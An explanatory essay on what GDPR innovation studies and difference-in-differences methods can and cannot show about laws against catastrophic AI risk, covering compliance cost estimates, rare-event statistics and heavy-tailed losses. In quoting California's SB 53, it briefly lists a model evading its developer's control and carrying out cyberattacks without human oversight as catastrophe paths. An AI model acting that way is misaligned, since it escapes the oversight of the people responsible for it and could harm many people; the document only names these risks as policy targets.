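# What average innovation effects can and cannot show about rules against catastrophic AI risk

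## The rules, the cost evidence and a running example

Rules against catastrophic AI risk are laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to guard against rare events that could do enormous harm. Such events include a model escaping its developer's control and a terrorist using a model to help plan a biological attack. California and New York have enacted such laws, and members of the US Congress have introduced several bills.

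Supporters and opponents of these rules mostly do not address each other's arguments. Opponents cite the costs that economists measured after earlier technology regulation, especially the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that took effect in 2018. Supporters point to the disasters that the rules aim to prevent, which studies that count investments or new apps do not measure.

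### The argument from cost

People cite evidence about the GDPR in AI debates far from Europe. Leroe-Munoz used it on behalf of a Californian business group in *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*. The economist Avi Goldfarb told Canadian legislators, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the GDPR had reduced innovation and helped the largest companies. He did not conclude that all AI rules do the same, and he judged the Canadian bill under discussion friendlier to start-ups. *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues similarly that the compliance costs and fines of Europe's newer AI law could deter American investment.

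*Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), which Joshua Levine wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sets out the general argument. An opportunity cost is what a person or society gives up by choosing one thing over another. For an AI rule, Levine counts the cost of administering it, the output that firms forgo in the short run, and the products and discoveries that never appear in the long run. He thinks the long-run losses could be very large because AI resembles electricity or the steam engine, so a badly placed rule holds back many industries at once.

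For evidence, he compares the United States with the European Union. The seven largest American technology firms have a combined market value 20 times that of the seven largest European ones, and in 2023 American start-ups drew 165 percent more venture capital than European ones. Levine calls Europe's habit of regulating new technologies in advance a key cause of the gap. But the two economies also differ in their capital markets, their languages and much else, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap regulation caused. Levine does not estimate the total cost of any AI rule. He does not think all regulation is bad, but he wants legislators to be as wary of a rule's downsides as they are of a technology's.

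Compliance costs are narrower and easier to count. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, starts from California's official assessment of new privacy rules. The state's economists assumed that a business needs 120 hours to complete its first risk assessment, at an average wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Complying with a second rule, on automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs, takes 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time. Rinehart extended these calculations to ten years and to all 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law. His preferred totals are $8–12 billion for the risk assessment rule and $31–49 billion for the automated decision rule.

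These totals look too high. For the state's narrower scenario, Rinehart reports ten-year costs of up to $7 billion and $28 billion, but the yearly figures he quotes from the state add up to at most about $0.8 billion and $3.1 billion, roughly a ninth as much. He also asked three AI chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers, and most of their answers were higher than the official estimates. Rinehart calls all of the estimates "heroic" and grants that the costs might be justified.

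Supporters seldom address these figures. In September 2026 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. It based its case on that summer's AI incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty under international law to regulate AI, comes closer to a direct reply. It discusses the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now because regulation would delay extraordinary benefits. The paper responds by citing another legal scholar, Cass Sunstein, who accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability.

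### What the rules require

Rules usually center on a safety framework, a public document in which the developer explains how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies and how it decides on release. California's law SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires one from frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law also requires developers to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Rep. Obernolte's office (2026) announced in July 2026, would add a yearly independent audit. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the very largest developers would also have to retain licensed outside verifiers, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic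 risk. Other proposals would limit development itself. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. All of this may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan was already reworking the FRONTIER Act.

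SB 53 defines the catastrophes in question quite precisely. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law lists three ways in which this could happen:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
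- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same definition. The $1 billion threshold is low compared with the disasters that dominate public argument, which include human extinction. Even so, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted in November that no incident disclosed by leading AI companies had so far involved more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

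These rules differ from most of the ones that AEI costed. The California privacy rules reach tens of thousands of businesses because they govern how firms use data and software. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, estimated that a bill on automated decisions would cost each firm $2–6 million over a decade, and that bill doesn't address catastrophic risk either. By contrast, SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues more broadly that rules on the uses of AI can be just as onerous as rules on the models, and often much more so.

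AEI did publish one estimate for a rule against catastrophe. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked chatbots to read a draft of New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours one developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in California's assessment, 2,810 hours would cost one developer about $283,000 and eight developers about $2.3 million. New York has since agreed to amend the act, with lower penalties and a revenue threshold of $500 million (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026).

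That is a trivial sum for companies of this size. But a count of paperwork hours leaves out auditors' fees, delayed releases and abandoned projects, and if a rule against catastrophe is expensive, most of the expense must come from these. The serious version of the cost argument is therefore Levine's, about lost innovation, and testing it requires a different kind of study.

### Five concepts

Benefit-cost analysis adds up all of a rule's benefits and costs, in money as far as possible, and compares the two. *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, a newsletter essay from Platypus Economics, introduces the idea with airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car and make death in a crash less likely. The buyer always pays but benefits only if there is a crash. The FRONTIER Act contains a test of this type, which counts the mitigation of a model's risk as acceptable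 when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Economists compare a certain cost with an uncertain benefit by using expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If a house worth $300,000 has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a given year, the expected loss is $300 a year. Nearly all owners of such houses lose nothing and a few lose a house, but $300 is a reasonable guide to what a year's protection is worth to an owner who can insure.

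An average effect is also a mean, but researchers calculate it from observed outcomes. They measure an outcome for many firms, regions or months and estimate how much a rule changed it on average. When the outcome is venture deals, app entry or patents, the result is an average innovation effect. The method works well for outcomes that occur often enough to count.

Catastrophic tail risk is a small or unknown probability of an extremely large loss. The name refers to the thin "tail" at the edge of a probability graph, where extreme outcomes sit. These outcomes can account for most of an expected value even if they never appear in the data. An insurer covering a million houses, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of fire per year, sees about a thousand fires a year and can check that estimate against its records, but no such records exist for a catastrophe that has not happened.

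Irreversible harm is harm that people cannot undo within any period that matters to the decision. Human extinction is the extreme case, and a released pathogen that becomes permanently established would also qualify. A house fire is costly but reversible, because the owner can rebuild. A harm can be very large and still be reversible. For example, a financial crash can destroy trillions of dollars in an economy that then recovers within a decade.

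### An invented example

This example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. A government is considering a rule for frontier developers, and four quantities matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | The rule's yearly cost, lost innovation included | $5 billion | Studies of compliance and innovation |
| L | The loss if the catastrophe happens | $10 trillion | Estimates of the damage in a given scenario |
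| p | The yearly probability of the catastrophe without the rule | Unknown | Past events, scenarios, expert judgement |
| r | The fraction of that probability that the rule removes | Unknown | Tests and audits of safeguards |

The invented loss L is the money value of everything destroyed, including lives, and is 10,000 times the property threshold in SB 53. The invented cost C is more than 2,000 times the $2.3 million in paperwork costs above, so nearly all of it represents lost innovation, which is a generous allowance for the opponents' argument.

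Without the rule, the expected loss each year is p × L. The rule lowers the probability from p to (1 − r) × p, and the expected loss falls in proportion. The difference, r × p × L, is the rule's expected benefit, which leaves:

expected net benefit per year = r × p × L − C

Suppose also, as another invented figure, that the rule removes a tenth of the risk, so r = 0.1. If p is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss without the rule is $10 billion a year. The rule prevents $1 billion of that loss and costs $5 billion, for a net loss of $4 billion. If p is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion, so the rule prevents $10 billion and, at the same cost C, produces a net gain of $5 billion.

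Now suppose an excellent new study shows that the true cost is half as large, $2.5 billion. The first case still fails, by $1.5 billion, and the second still passes, by $7.5 billion. The better estimate of C is useful and could decide a closer case. But the study provides no information about L, p or r, because its data on deals, apps or patents don't include those quantities.

Even C is something a study like this can measure only in part. Levine worries that a rule might prevent a life-saving drug, but losing a single breakthrough can barely change an average over thousands of ordinary firms, so rare gains are as hard to detect as rare disasters. The example avoids this problem by stipulating C, which a real government could not do.

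Opponents also make arguments about the other quantities. In the piece on the RAISE Act, Rinehart doubts that the law would stop anyone from building a weapon, because he thinks the danger lies in access to hazardous materials and not in the models. If he is right, r is small for weapons risks, but his estimate of 1,070 to 2,810 hours would be the same if he were wrong. Supporters, in turn, make claims about C. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* argues for the law partly on the grounds that it will not harm innovation, which a good cost study could refute.

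The example leaves p and r blank because researchers do not agree on either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, reports that experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters. One alarming estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic and put the probability of a lethal AI catastrophe above 10 percent, according to *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), a Center for Data Innovation essay that argues against slowing down. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods for analysing frontier AI risk, cites signs that research on the benefits of AI is far outpacing research on its risks.

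## Reading a study of regulation's effect on innovation

To estimate how much a rule reduces innovation, economists need to know what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. Many estimate the effect using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one.

### How the method works

Suppose the government in the invented example looks for evidence about C by studying an older technology rule that applied in one region but not in a neighboring one. The table shows invented counts of venture deals, in which investors buy a stake in a young company.

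| | Year before the rule | Year after the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated region | 1,000 | 950 | −50 |
| Unregulated region | 800 | 900 | +100 |

The unregulated region gained 100 deals over the same period, so the method assumes that the regulated region would also have gained 100 without the regulation and reached 1,100. It reached only 950, so the estimated effect is a loss of 150 deals, or about 14 percent of the expected total. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the loss at 50 because it leaves out the expected gain. The 150-deal estimate depends on three assumptions.

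Parallel trends means that, without the rule, both regions would have changed by the same amount. If the regulated region was entering a recession and would have stayed at 1,000 deals without the rule, the rule prevented only 50 deals and the estimate is three times the true effect. Researchers usually check that the two groups moved together before the rule, but that cannot prove they would have continued to.

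No spillover means that the rule does not affect the unregulated group. Suppose the rule caused 50 deals to move to the unregulated region. Without the rule, the unregulated region would have had 850 deals and the regulated one 1,050. The rule then reduced deals in the regulated region by 100, not 150, and the two regions together lost only 50. If the rule instead frightens investors in both regions, both totals fall and the gap between them understates the loss.

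The method also estimates the effect only on the outcome being measured, and that measurement can be wrong. *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (Johnson 2022), a review of the GDPR literature, describes a study by Johnson, Goldberg and Shriver that used data from Adobe's website-tracking software. Recorded visits and sales fell by about 12 percent after the GDPR. But the software may also have stopped recording users who refused consent, so some of the fall could be due to missing data. The researchers could establish only that real page views and sales fell by at least about 0.5 percent.

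The GDPR also makes the other two assumptions doubtful. It took effect in 28 EU countries and three neighbors at once, so any other shock to Europe's economy after May 2018 can look like an effect of the law. Few places similar to Europe are unaffected by the law. It binds foreign firms that serve EU residents, and Johnson notes that international firms may apply its standards worldwide because that is cheaper than running two systems.

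### Studies that found losses

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares EU ventures with American ones, using 21,726 deals made from July 2017 to September 2018 and recorded in Crunchbase, a database of young technology companies. After the GDPR took effect, the EU had 17.6 percent fewer deals than expected from the American trend. Ventures up to three years old had 19 percent fewer.

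The direction of this result is steadier than its size. Another standard model of the same data gives a drop of 9 percent, and leaving out May 2018, when investors may already have been reacting, gives 23 percent. The estimated loss of funding was $13.9 million a week for each country and industry category, but it fell to $3.4 million when the researchers capped the largest weekly totals, because a few giant deals dominated the average. They also report that the average deal shrank by 39.6 percent, but that figure is a change in the logarithm of deal size, equal to an ordinary drop of about 33 percent. According to Johnson, the number of deals fell by 26 percent in the version they published in 2021.

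Jia and colleagues warn that spillovers could bias their estimates in either direction. The comparison exaggerates the loss if investors moved money from Europe to America, and understates it if they became warier everywhere. A little evidence supports the second possibility. Kircher and Foerderer, whose work Johnson reviews, found slightly more closures and slightly fewer venture deals among American app start-ups after the GDPR.

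In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the same group and Mario Leccese studied deals over a longer period, from 2014 to 2019, and separated investors by where they were based. After the GDPR, American investors led 20.6 percent fewer EU deals a month, relative to deals in American ventures, and the amounts fell by 13.2 percent. For EU investors the drops were 13 percent and 4.5 percent, but neither was statistically significant, so the data were consistent with no effect and also with a substantial drop.

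*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of this paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that the sample contained 97,717 deals and that American investment in the EU fell by about $1.6 billion a year. The decline eased over time, which the 2018 paper could not have detected because it had only four months of data from after the law took effect. American investors also joined more European deals as junior partners to a local investor. The paper puts the rise in joint deals at about 37 percent, while the summary puts it at 37 percentage points. Because these quantities are very different, it is worth checking the summary against the original.

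The largest losses appear in the app market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) follows 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It concludes that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The paper also models the market's long-run state with and without the law. In the model, the GDPR reduces consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third.

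Johnson describes the evidence on exit and entry as a before-and-after comparison, which the researchers supplemented with a survey of German developers. Without an unregulated comparison group, anything else that changed in the store in mid-2018 could be mistaken for an effect of the law. But a store that serves the whole world has no obvious comparison group, and other causes would have to be large to explain a halving of entry. The figure for consumer surplus is less certain because it also depends on the model's assumptions about what users want.

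Lost innovation can harm people's health as well as the economy. Jia and colleagues cite research by Miller and Tucker, which found that state privacy laws slowed the adoption of electronic medical records in American hospitals. Miller and Tucker estimate that a 10 percent increase in adoption can prevent 16 infant deaths per 100,000 births. A complete estimate of C would include harms like these.

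### Studies that point elsewhere

Some outcomes changed little. Koski and Valmari, whose study Johnson reviews, examined nearly 267,000 European and American firms. They found no statistically significant effect on profit margins overall, and a reduction of 1.9 percent in data-intensive sectors. Lefrere and colleagues found no change in how much new content news websites produced.

*The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation in Firms* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2022) found more, though less ambitious, innovation after the GDPR. The study used a yearly survey of German firms, with data on 6,349 of them from 2011 to 2020. In 2019 the survey asked whether data protection rules had helped or hindered innovation, and 35 percent of firms reported hindrance while 4.7 percent reported help. The researchers compared both groups with firms that reported no effect, before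 and after 2018.

Among the hindered firms, the share of sales from products that were new to the firm but not to the market rose by 0.9 percentage points, while the share from products new to the market fell by 0.6 points. That fall equals more than a third of the average share for such products, which was 1.6 percent across the sample. The firms that reported help shifted in the same direction and by more, with a gain of 3.3 points and a loss of 1.5.

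This is weak evidence that the GDPR stimulated innovation. The comparison firms were also German, so the law applied to them too. The groups were based on firms' own survey answers, and a company that happened to be developing new products in 2018 was more likely to run into the data rules and report it. That would make the affected firms look more innovative even if the law had no effect. Among innovating firms, 43 percent reported hindrance, compared with 21 percent of the others. The survey question also did not name the GDPR.

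Some of the extra innovation may also simply be compliance. Blind and colleagues think firms had to adapt their products to the law and made small improvements as they did so. Meanwhile, the decline in products new to the market is close to the long-run loss that worries Levine.

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, rejects the idea that major EU laws have suppressed innovation. Whether its counts of European Patent Office applications look bad for the GDPR depends on which patents are included. Between 2015–17 and 2019–22, applications in computer security and cryptography grew by 22.6 percent from the EU and 47.4 percent from the United States. Among those with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, EU applications grew by 70.9 percent and American ones by 44.2 percent.

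Tomić and Dragičević treat these international patents as the high-quality ones. The filter may instead reflect cross-border teamwork, since a French firm working with a German partner crosses a national border while a Californian firm working with a Texan one does not. The choice of technology matters even more. A privacy law creates demand for security products, so growth in security patents reveals little about the apps and data-driven start-ups that other researchers counted.

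They also used synthetic control, a relative of difference-in-differences in which researchers build the comparison group as a weighted mix of countries that tracked the regulated one beforehand. Against a mix of the United States and Japan, the EU's share of privacy patents came out 4.6 percentage points lower than expected. When they ran the same test on 11 other countries, two showed larger drops, so the result could easily be chance. (Two of the 11, Britain and Norway, were under the GDPR themselves.)

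Tomić and Dragičević challenge Levine most directly on the gap between Europe and America, which he considers regulation a key cause of. They estimate that regulation explains about 2 percent of the gap in research and development spending, with a margin of error from −4 to 10 percent. They attribute far more to fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding. However, they measure regulation with a general index of product market rules, which is a poor stand-in for the GDPR or AI law. The shares they assign to the six causes also add up to more than 150 percent because the causes overlap, so any single share is hard to interpret.

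Evidence about the EU AI Act is even weaker. Tomić and Dragičević date the law from 2021, when the European Commission proposed it, and compare AI patents in 2016–20 with those in 2021 alone. Applications from the EU grew by 98 percent and those from the US by 79 percent. But the EU did not adopt the Act until 2024, so no company had duties under it in 2021, and many of that year's patents must have come from research that began before the proposal. The EU was also spending heavily on chips and digital research, and the researchers concede that they cannot separate the effect of that spending from that of the regulation.

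The same objections would apply to a study that found a decline after 2021. A useful estimate of the AI Act's effect will need several years of data from after its duties begin, and a comparison group that the worldwide AI boom has affected in the same way. For now, researchers cannot use the Act to estimate C.

### Why researchers seldom measure the benefits

The GDPR exists to protect personal data, yet none of these studies measured how much better protected anyone's data became.

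| Study | What the researchers counted | Compared with | Benefit measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2018 paper | Venture deals and funding | US ventures | None |
| Jia and colleagues, 2025 paper | Venture deals by investors' location | US ventures | None |
| Janßen and colleagues | App exit and entry, modelled consumer surplus | The period before the law | None |
| Blind and colleagues | Sales from new products, cost savings | German firms reporting no effect | Gains in firms' own innovation, not in privacy |
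| Tomić and Dragičević | Patents and research spending | US and other countries | Growth in security patents, not in privacy |

Jia and colleagues acknowledge the omission and point out that less investment could even be good for society if the missing firms would have done harm. Johnson suggests that researchers have documented the GDPR's unintended consequences and perhaps neglected the intended ones, which he says are hard to evaluate.

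The benefits of a privacy law are harder to measure than its costs. Costs tend to fall on firms, whose deals, products and profits already appear in databases. The benefits go to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom gain only a little. Nobody buys or sells those gains separately, so they have no market price. Some arrive years later, for instance when a thief breaks into a company that has already deleted its old customer files. Many are harms that never happened, such as a leak that better security prevented, and no database lists them.

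Counting the harms that do occur does not easily solve this problem. The GDPR should make data breaches rarer, but it also requires firms to report them within 72 hours. Johnson explains that firms may therefore notice and report more breaches even as the true number falls. A law that requires AI developers to report safety incidents could likewise increase reported incidents while actual incidents decline.

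A few researchers have tried to measure the benefits. Before the GDPR took effect, Sobolewski and Paliński asked Polish university students to choose between hypothetical packages of data rights and calculated what the students would pay for them. Johnson reports that the students valued four of the law's rights at a combined €6.50 per person per month. If all of the EU's roughly 450 million residents valued them that highly, the total would be about €35 billion a year, many times the $1.6 billion drop in American investment. Polish students do not represent Europe, people often overstate in surveys what they would pay, and the $1.6 billion is only part of the law's cost. Still, a benefit that might be this large can't safely be left out of an assessment of the law.

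Other evidence is less encouraging for the law's supporters. Presthus and Sørum surveyed Norwegian students every year from 2018 to 2020 and found no increase in their awareness of privacy or their sense of control over their data. Several teams found that websites shared less data with outside companies after May 2018, but that sharing returned to its earlier level within months.

Demirer and colleagues found that EU firms stored and processed less data on Microsoft's cloud service after the GDPR. Johnson counts this as a sign of better privacy, since firms that hold less data can leak less of it, but an economist who studies productivity might count the same change as a loss.

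Blind and colleagues also cite a survey by Cisco, a seller of network security products, in which firms ready for the GDPR reported fewer and smaller data breaches. Well-run firms are probably more likely both to prepare for a new law and to avoid breaches, so the comparison can't show that the law reduced breaches.

Each of these obstacles is larger for rules against catastrophic AI risk. Such rules would benefit whole populations, and perhaps future generations, by preventing an event that may never have happened before.

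### What an estimate can contribute to C

C is a yearly sum of money, but most of these studies report percentages of deals, apps or sales, and converting those percentages into money takes further assumptions. If each of the invented 150 missing deals would have brought in $20 million, the missing investment is $3 billion. The investors still have that money and can use it elsewhere, so the loss is the difference between what society would gain from these ventures and what it gains from the money's next-best use. If those gains are $1.50 and $1.20 per dollar, the loss is 30 cents per dollar, or $0.9 billion a year.

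All of those figures are invented, but the real $1.6 billion needs the same treatment before any of it can enter C. A reader who wants to use a published estimate in this way can work through these questions:

- Which firms did the rule cover? The GDPR reaches almost every business that handles personal data, and SB 53 only a handful of developers. A percentage drop in start-up funding under the first law is not a forecast for the second.
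- Whose losses count? A government that considers only its own economy should include the value of deals that moved abroad. One that considers everybody's welfare should subtract what those deals produced in their new location.
- Did firms obey the rule? In surveys, most firms admitted that they did not yet comply with the GDPR when it took effect, and regulators were slow to enforce it. A rule with strict enforcement could cost more than the estimates imply.
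- Does the loss recur every year? One-off adjustment costs, and reactions that fade as the American investors' did, should not enter C at full size indefinitely.
- How much do the estimates vary? For venture deals after the GDPR, a range of 9 to 26 percent represents the published results better than any single number, and even that range leaves out statistical error.
- Does C already contain this loss? Fewer deals, fewer new apps and lower consumer surplus are partly the same loss at different stages, so adding them together counts it more than once.
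- Did the rule also create something? The GDPR increased demand for encryption and compliance software. The profits and useful inventions that resulted belong in the calculation as a deduction.
- Did the researchers measure what the rule was for? If they did not, their estimate can inform C, but it is no reason to enter a benefit of zero.

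## Why such a study cannot detect a change in disaster risk

Studies of average innovation effects cannot show whether a rule made a catastrophe less likely, for five reasons. Better data would help with only some of them, even if it included a perfect record of every disaster.

### The studies count deals, apps and patents

Data on deals, apps and patents don't include disasters. In the invented example, a study of deals would give almost the same result whether r was 0 or 0.9.

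Investors' expectations are a possible exception. If investors thought a rule made a ruinous disaster less likely, they might fund more ventures, which would show up in the data, but the effect would be tiny. Suppose, again with invented figures, that p is 0.5 percent a year, that the catastrophe would wipe out an investment, and that the rule removes a tenth of the risk. The expected return then rises by 0.05 percentage points a year. Estimates of the GDPR's effect on deals already range from 9 to 26 percent, so nobody could detect the effect of a change that small. Any effect would also reflect investors' beliefs about the risk, which may be wrong.

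Comparing how often disasters happen with and without the rule would not solve the problem, because we don't already know what catastrophes from frontier AI would look like, and they are not likely to appear often enough for ordinary statistics to work. Drug regulators can make a similar comparison because, as *Dark Speculation* explains, doctors already know what liver damage looks like, and testing a new drug makes such harm likely to appear often enough to measure.

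### Too few disasters to count

With the same invented figures, the rule cuts the yearly probability from 0.5 to 0.45 percent. At a loss L of $10 trillion, that cut is worth $5 billion a year, as much as the rule costs. But the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 95.1 percent without the rule (0.995 to the tenth power) and 95.6 percent with it. Someone who at first thought the rule equally likely to work or do nothing should, after ten years without one, put the probability that it works at 50.1 percent.

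Observing more places would help if each faced its own independent risk. The power of a study is the probability that it finds a statistically significant effect when a real effect of a given size exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. A jurisdiction-year is one jurisdiction observed for one year. For two groups of equal size, the number of jurisdiction-years needed in each is roughly:

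n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the yearly probability without the rule, and p₂ is the yearly probability with it. The constant 7.85 corresponds to 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level. The table shows the formula's results for the invented p of 0.5 percent.

| Fraction of risk removed (r) | Jurisdiction-years needed in each group | Expected disasters in the unregulated group | Expected disasters in the regulated group |
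|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 300,000 | About 1,480 | About 1,340 |
| 0.5 | About 9,400 | 47 | 23 |
| 1 | About 1,600 | 8 | 0 |

With 100 countries in each group, confirming that the rule removes a tenth of the risk would take almost 3,000 years and more than 2,800 catastrophes. Even if the rule eliminated the risk entirely, confirming that would take 16 years of data and eight catastrophes in the countries without the rule.

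A quiet record also puts only a loose limit on the risk. If the yearly probability is p, the probability of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 percent, because with any higher p, a quiet record would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

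Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits it to the Canadian statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong. For ten quiet years the rule gives 3/10, or 30 percent, but it is rough with so few years, and the exact limit is 25.9 percent. Lowering the limit to 0.5 percent would take about 600 quiet years.

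Supporters of a rule should not treat the upper limit of 26 percent as an estimate of the risk. In the invented example, with r at 0.1, doing so would give the rule a benefit of $260 billion a year, and the only evidence for that benefit would be that the record is short. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in decisions.

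One recommended approach is to start with a prior, a probability distribution that represents what people already know, and update it with the record. Priors meant to represent ignorance can produce different estimates. After ten years without a disaster, one common choice (a uniform prior) gives an average yearly risk of 8.3 percent and another (the Jeffreys prior) gives 4.5 percent. The record is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the priors. A usable estimate of the yearly risk, p, therefore requires evidence from outside the record.

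### A global catastrophe has no control group

The power calculation assumed that disasters strike one jurisdiction at a time, but an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes human control could harm both regulated and unregulated countries.

Suppose one region adopts the invented rule, which lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.45 percent. The other region faces the same catastrophe, so its risk also falls by 0.05 percentage points. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first, which gives an estimate of zero. Spillovers between regions can distort estimates in studies of venture deals, but here the spillover is as large as the effect and cancels it.

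The comparison also fails if a developer in the unregulated region causes the catastrophe. Both regions suffer it, so the difference between them is again zero. That result would not show whether the rule had made the regulated developers safer.

Adding countries does not help if a single catastrophe would hit all of them. Two hundred countries observed for ten years give 2,000 jurisdiction-years but only ten independent observations. Researchers could drop the control group and compare the whole world before and after the rule, but they would still have very few observations. They also could not separate the rule's effect from other changes over those years, including changes in how capable the models were.

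Smaller disasters would be easier to study. An event just large enough to meet SB 53's definition could affect only one city, and researchers could attribute it to the developer whose model contributed and compare regulated developers with unregulated ones. But SB 53 covers so few companies that a decade would give at most about 80 company-years of data. Those companies also train the most capable models, so comparing them with smaller developers would mix the effect of the rule with the effect of capability. Researchers could get more data by counting precursor events, which complete only part of a path to disaster and so happen more often.

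### Average losses are usually too low

Every catastrophe in the invented example costs $10 trillion. Real disasters vary in size, and their losses often have a heavy tail, which means that a few enormous events account for much of the total. A power law is a simple model of this:

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss that counts as a disaster, and a lower α (alpha) means a heavier tail. In an invented example, m is $1 billion and α is 1.1. The mean loss is then m × α / (α − 1), or $11 billion, but about 93 percent of disasters cost less than that.

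*On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) gives a formula for the share of the total that comes from the largest events. For the largest fraction q of events, that share is q raised to the power (α − 1)/α. When α is 1.1, the worst 1 percent of disasters cause 66 percent of all losses, and the worst 0.1 percent cause 53 percent.

Suppose researchers have records of 100 such disasters. There is a 90 percent chance that none is among the worst one in a thousand, and in that case the average recorded loss will be about $5.1 billion, less than half the true mean. In the other 10 percent of cases, it will be about $67 billion. The sample mean is correct on average over all possible histories, but researchers see only one history, and in most histories the sample mean is too low.

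Estimates improve slowly as more data is collected. Taleb and Douady simulated samples from this distribution and estimated the top 1 percent's share of the total. The average estimate was 41 percent with 1,000 observations and still only 61 percent with 100 million.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 armed conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They estimated the shape of the tail of the casualty distribution and extended it to the largest possible loss, the whole world population. The resulting mean was at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded casualties. They report that their results hold even if a third of the conflicts are missing from the data. The extension is harder to check, because no recorded conflict killed more than 19 percent of the world's people.

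Flood planners can make a similar mistake. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes planners who build levees to withstand the worst flood on record. That flood was worse than any before it, so the same method would have failed to predict it.

How serious this problem is for AI depends on α, which nobody can estimate from past AI disasters because none have happened. If α were 2, the worst 0.1 percent of events would account for only about 3 percent of losses, and the sample mean would be a much better guide to the true mean. If α were 1 or less, the true mean would be infinite unless something capped the losses, a difficulty related to the economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem".

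Economists call a version of this problem in currency markets the peso problem. Mexico kept the peso at a fixed rate to the dollar until 1976, yet peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits. The extra interest probably compensated depositors for the risk of a devaluation, which came in 1976, but anyone who looked only at the years before it would have seen an easy profit. Suppose, for illustration, that a currency has a 10 percent chance each year of losing half its value. Then 5 percentage points of extra interest roughly cover the expected loss, but 59 percent of five-year records will contain no devaluation and will show a steady gain.

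Corsetti and Marin found a century of currency data consistent with models in which the probability of such rare events changes over time. But the peso explanation is easy to abuse, because an economist can explain almost any puzzling profit by proposing a disaster that has not happened yet. Supporters of an AI rule would do the same if they attributed every quiet year to luck. A record long enough to contain some crises helps check such claims, but frontier AI has no record that long.

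### Disasters that leave no observers

A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records therefore make such disasters look rarer than they are.

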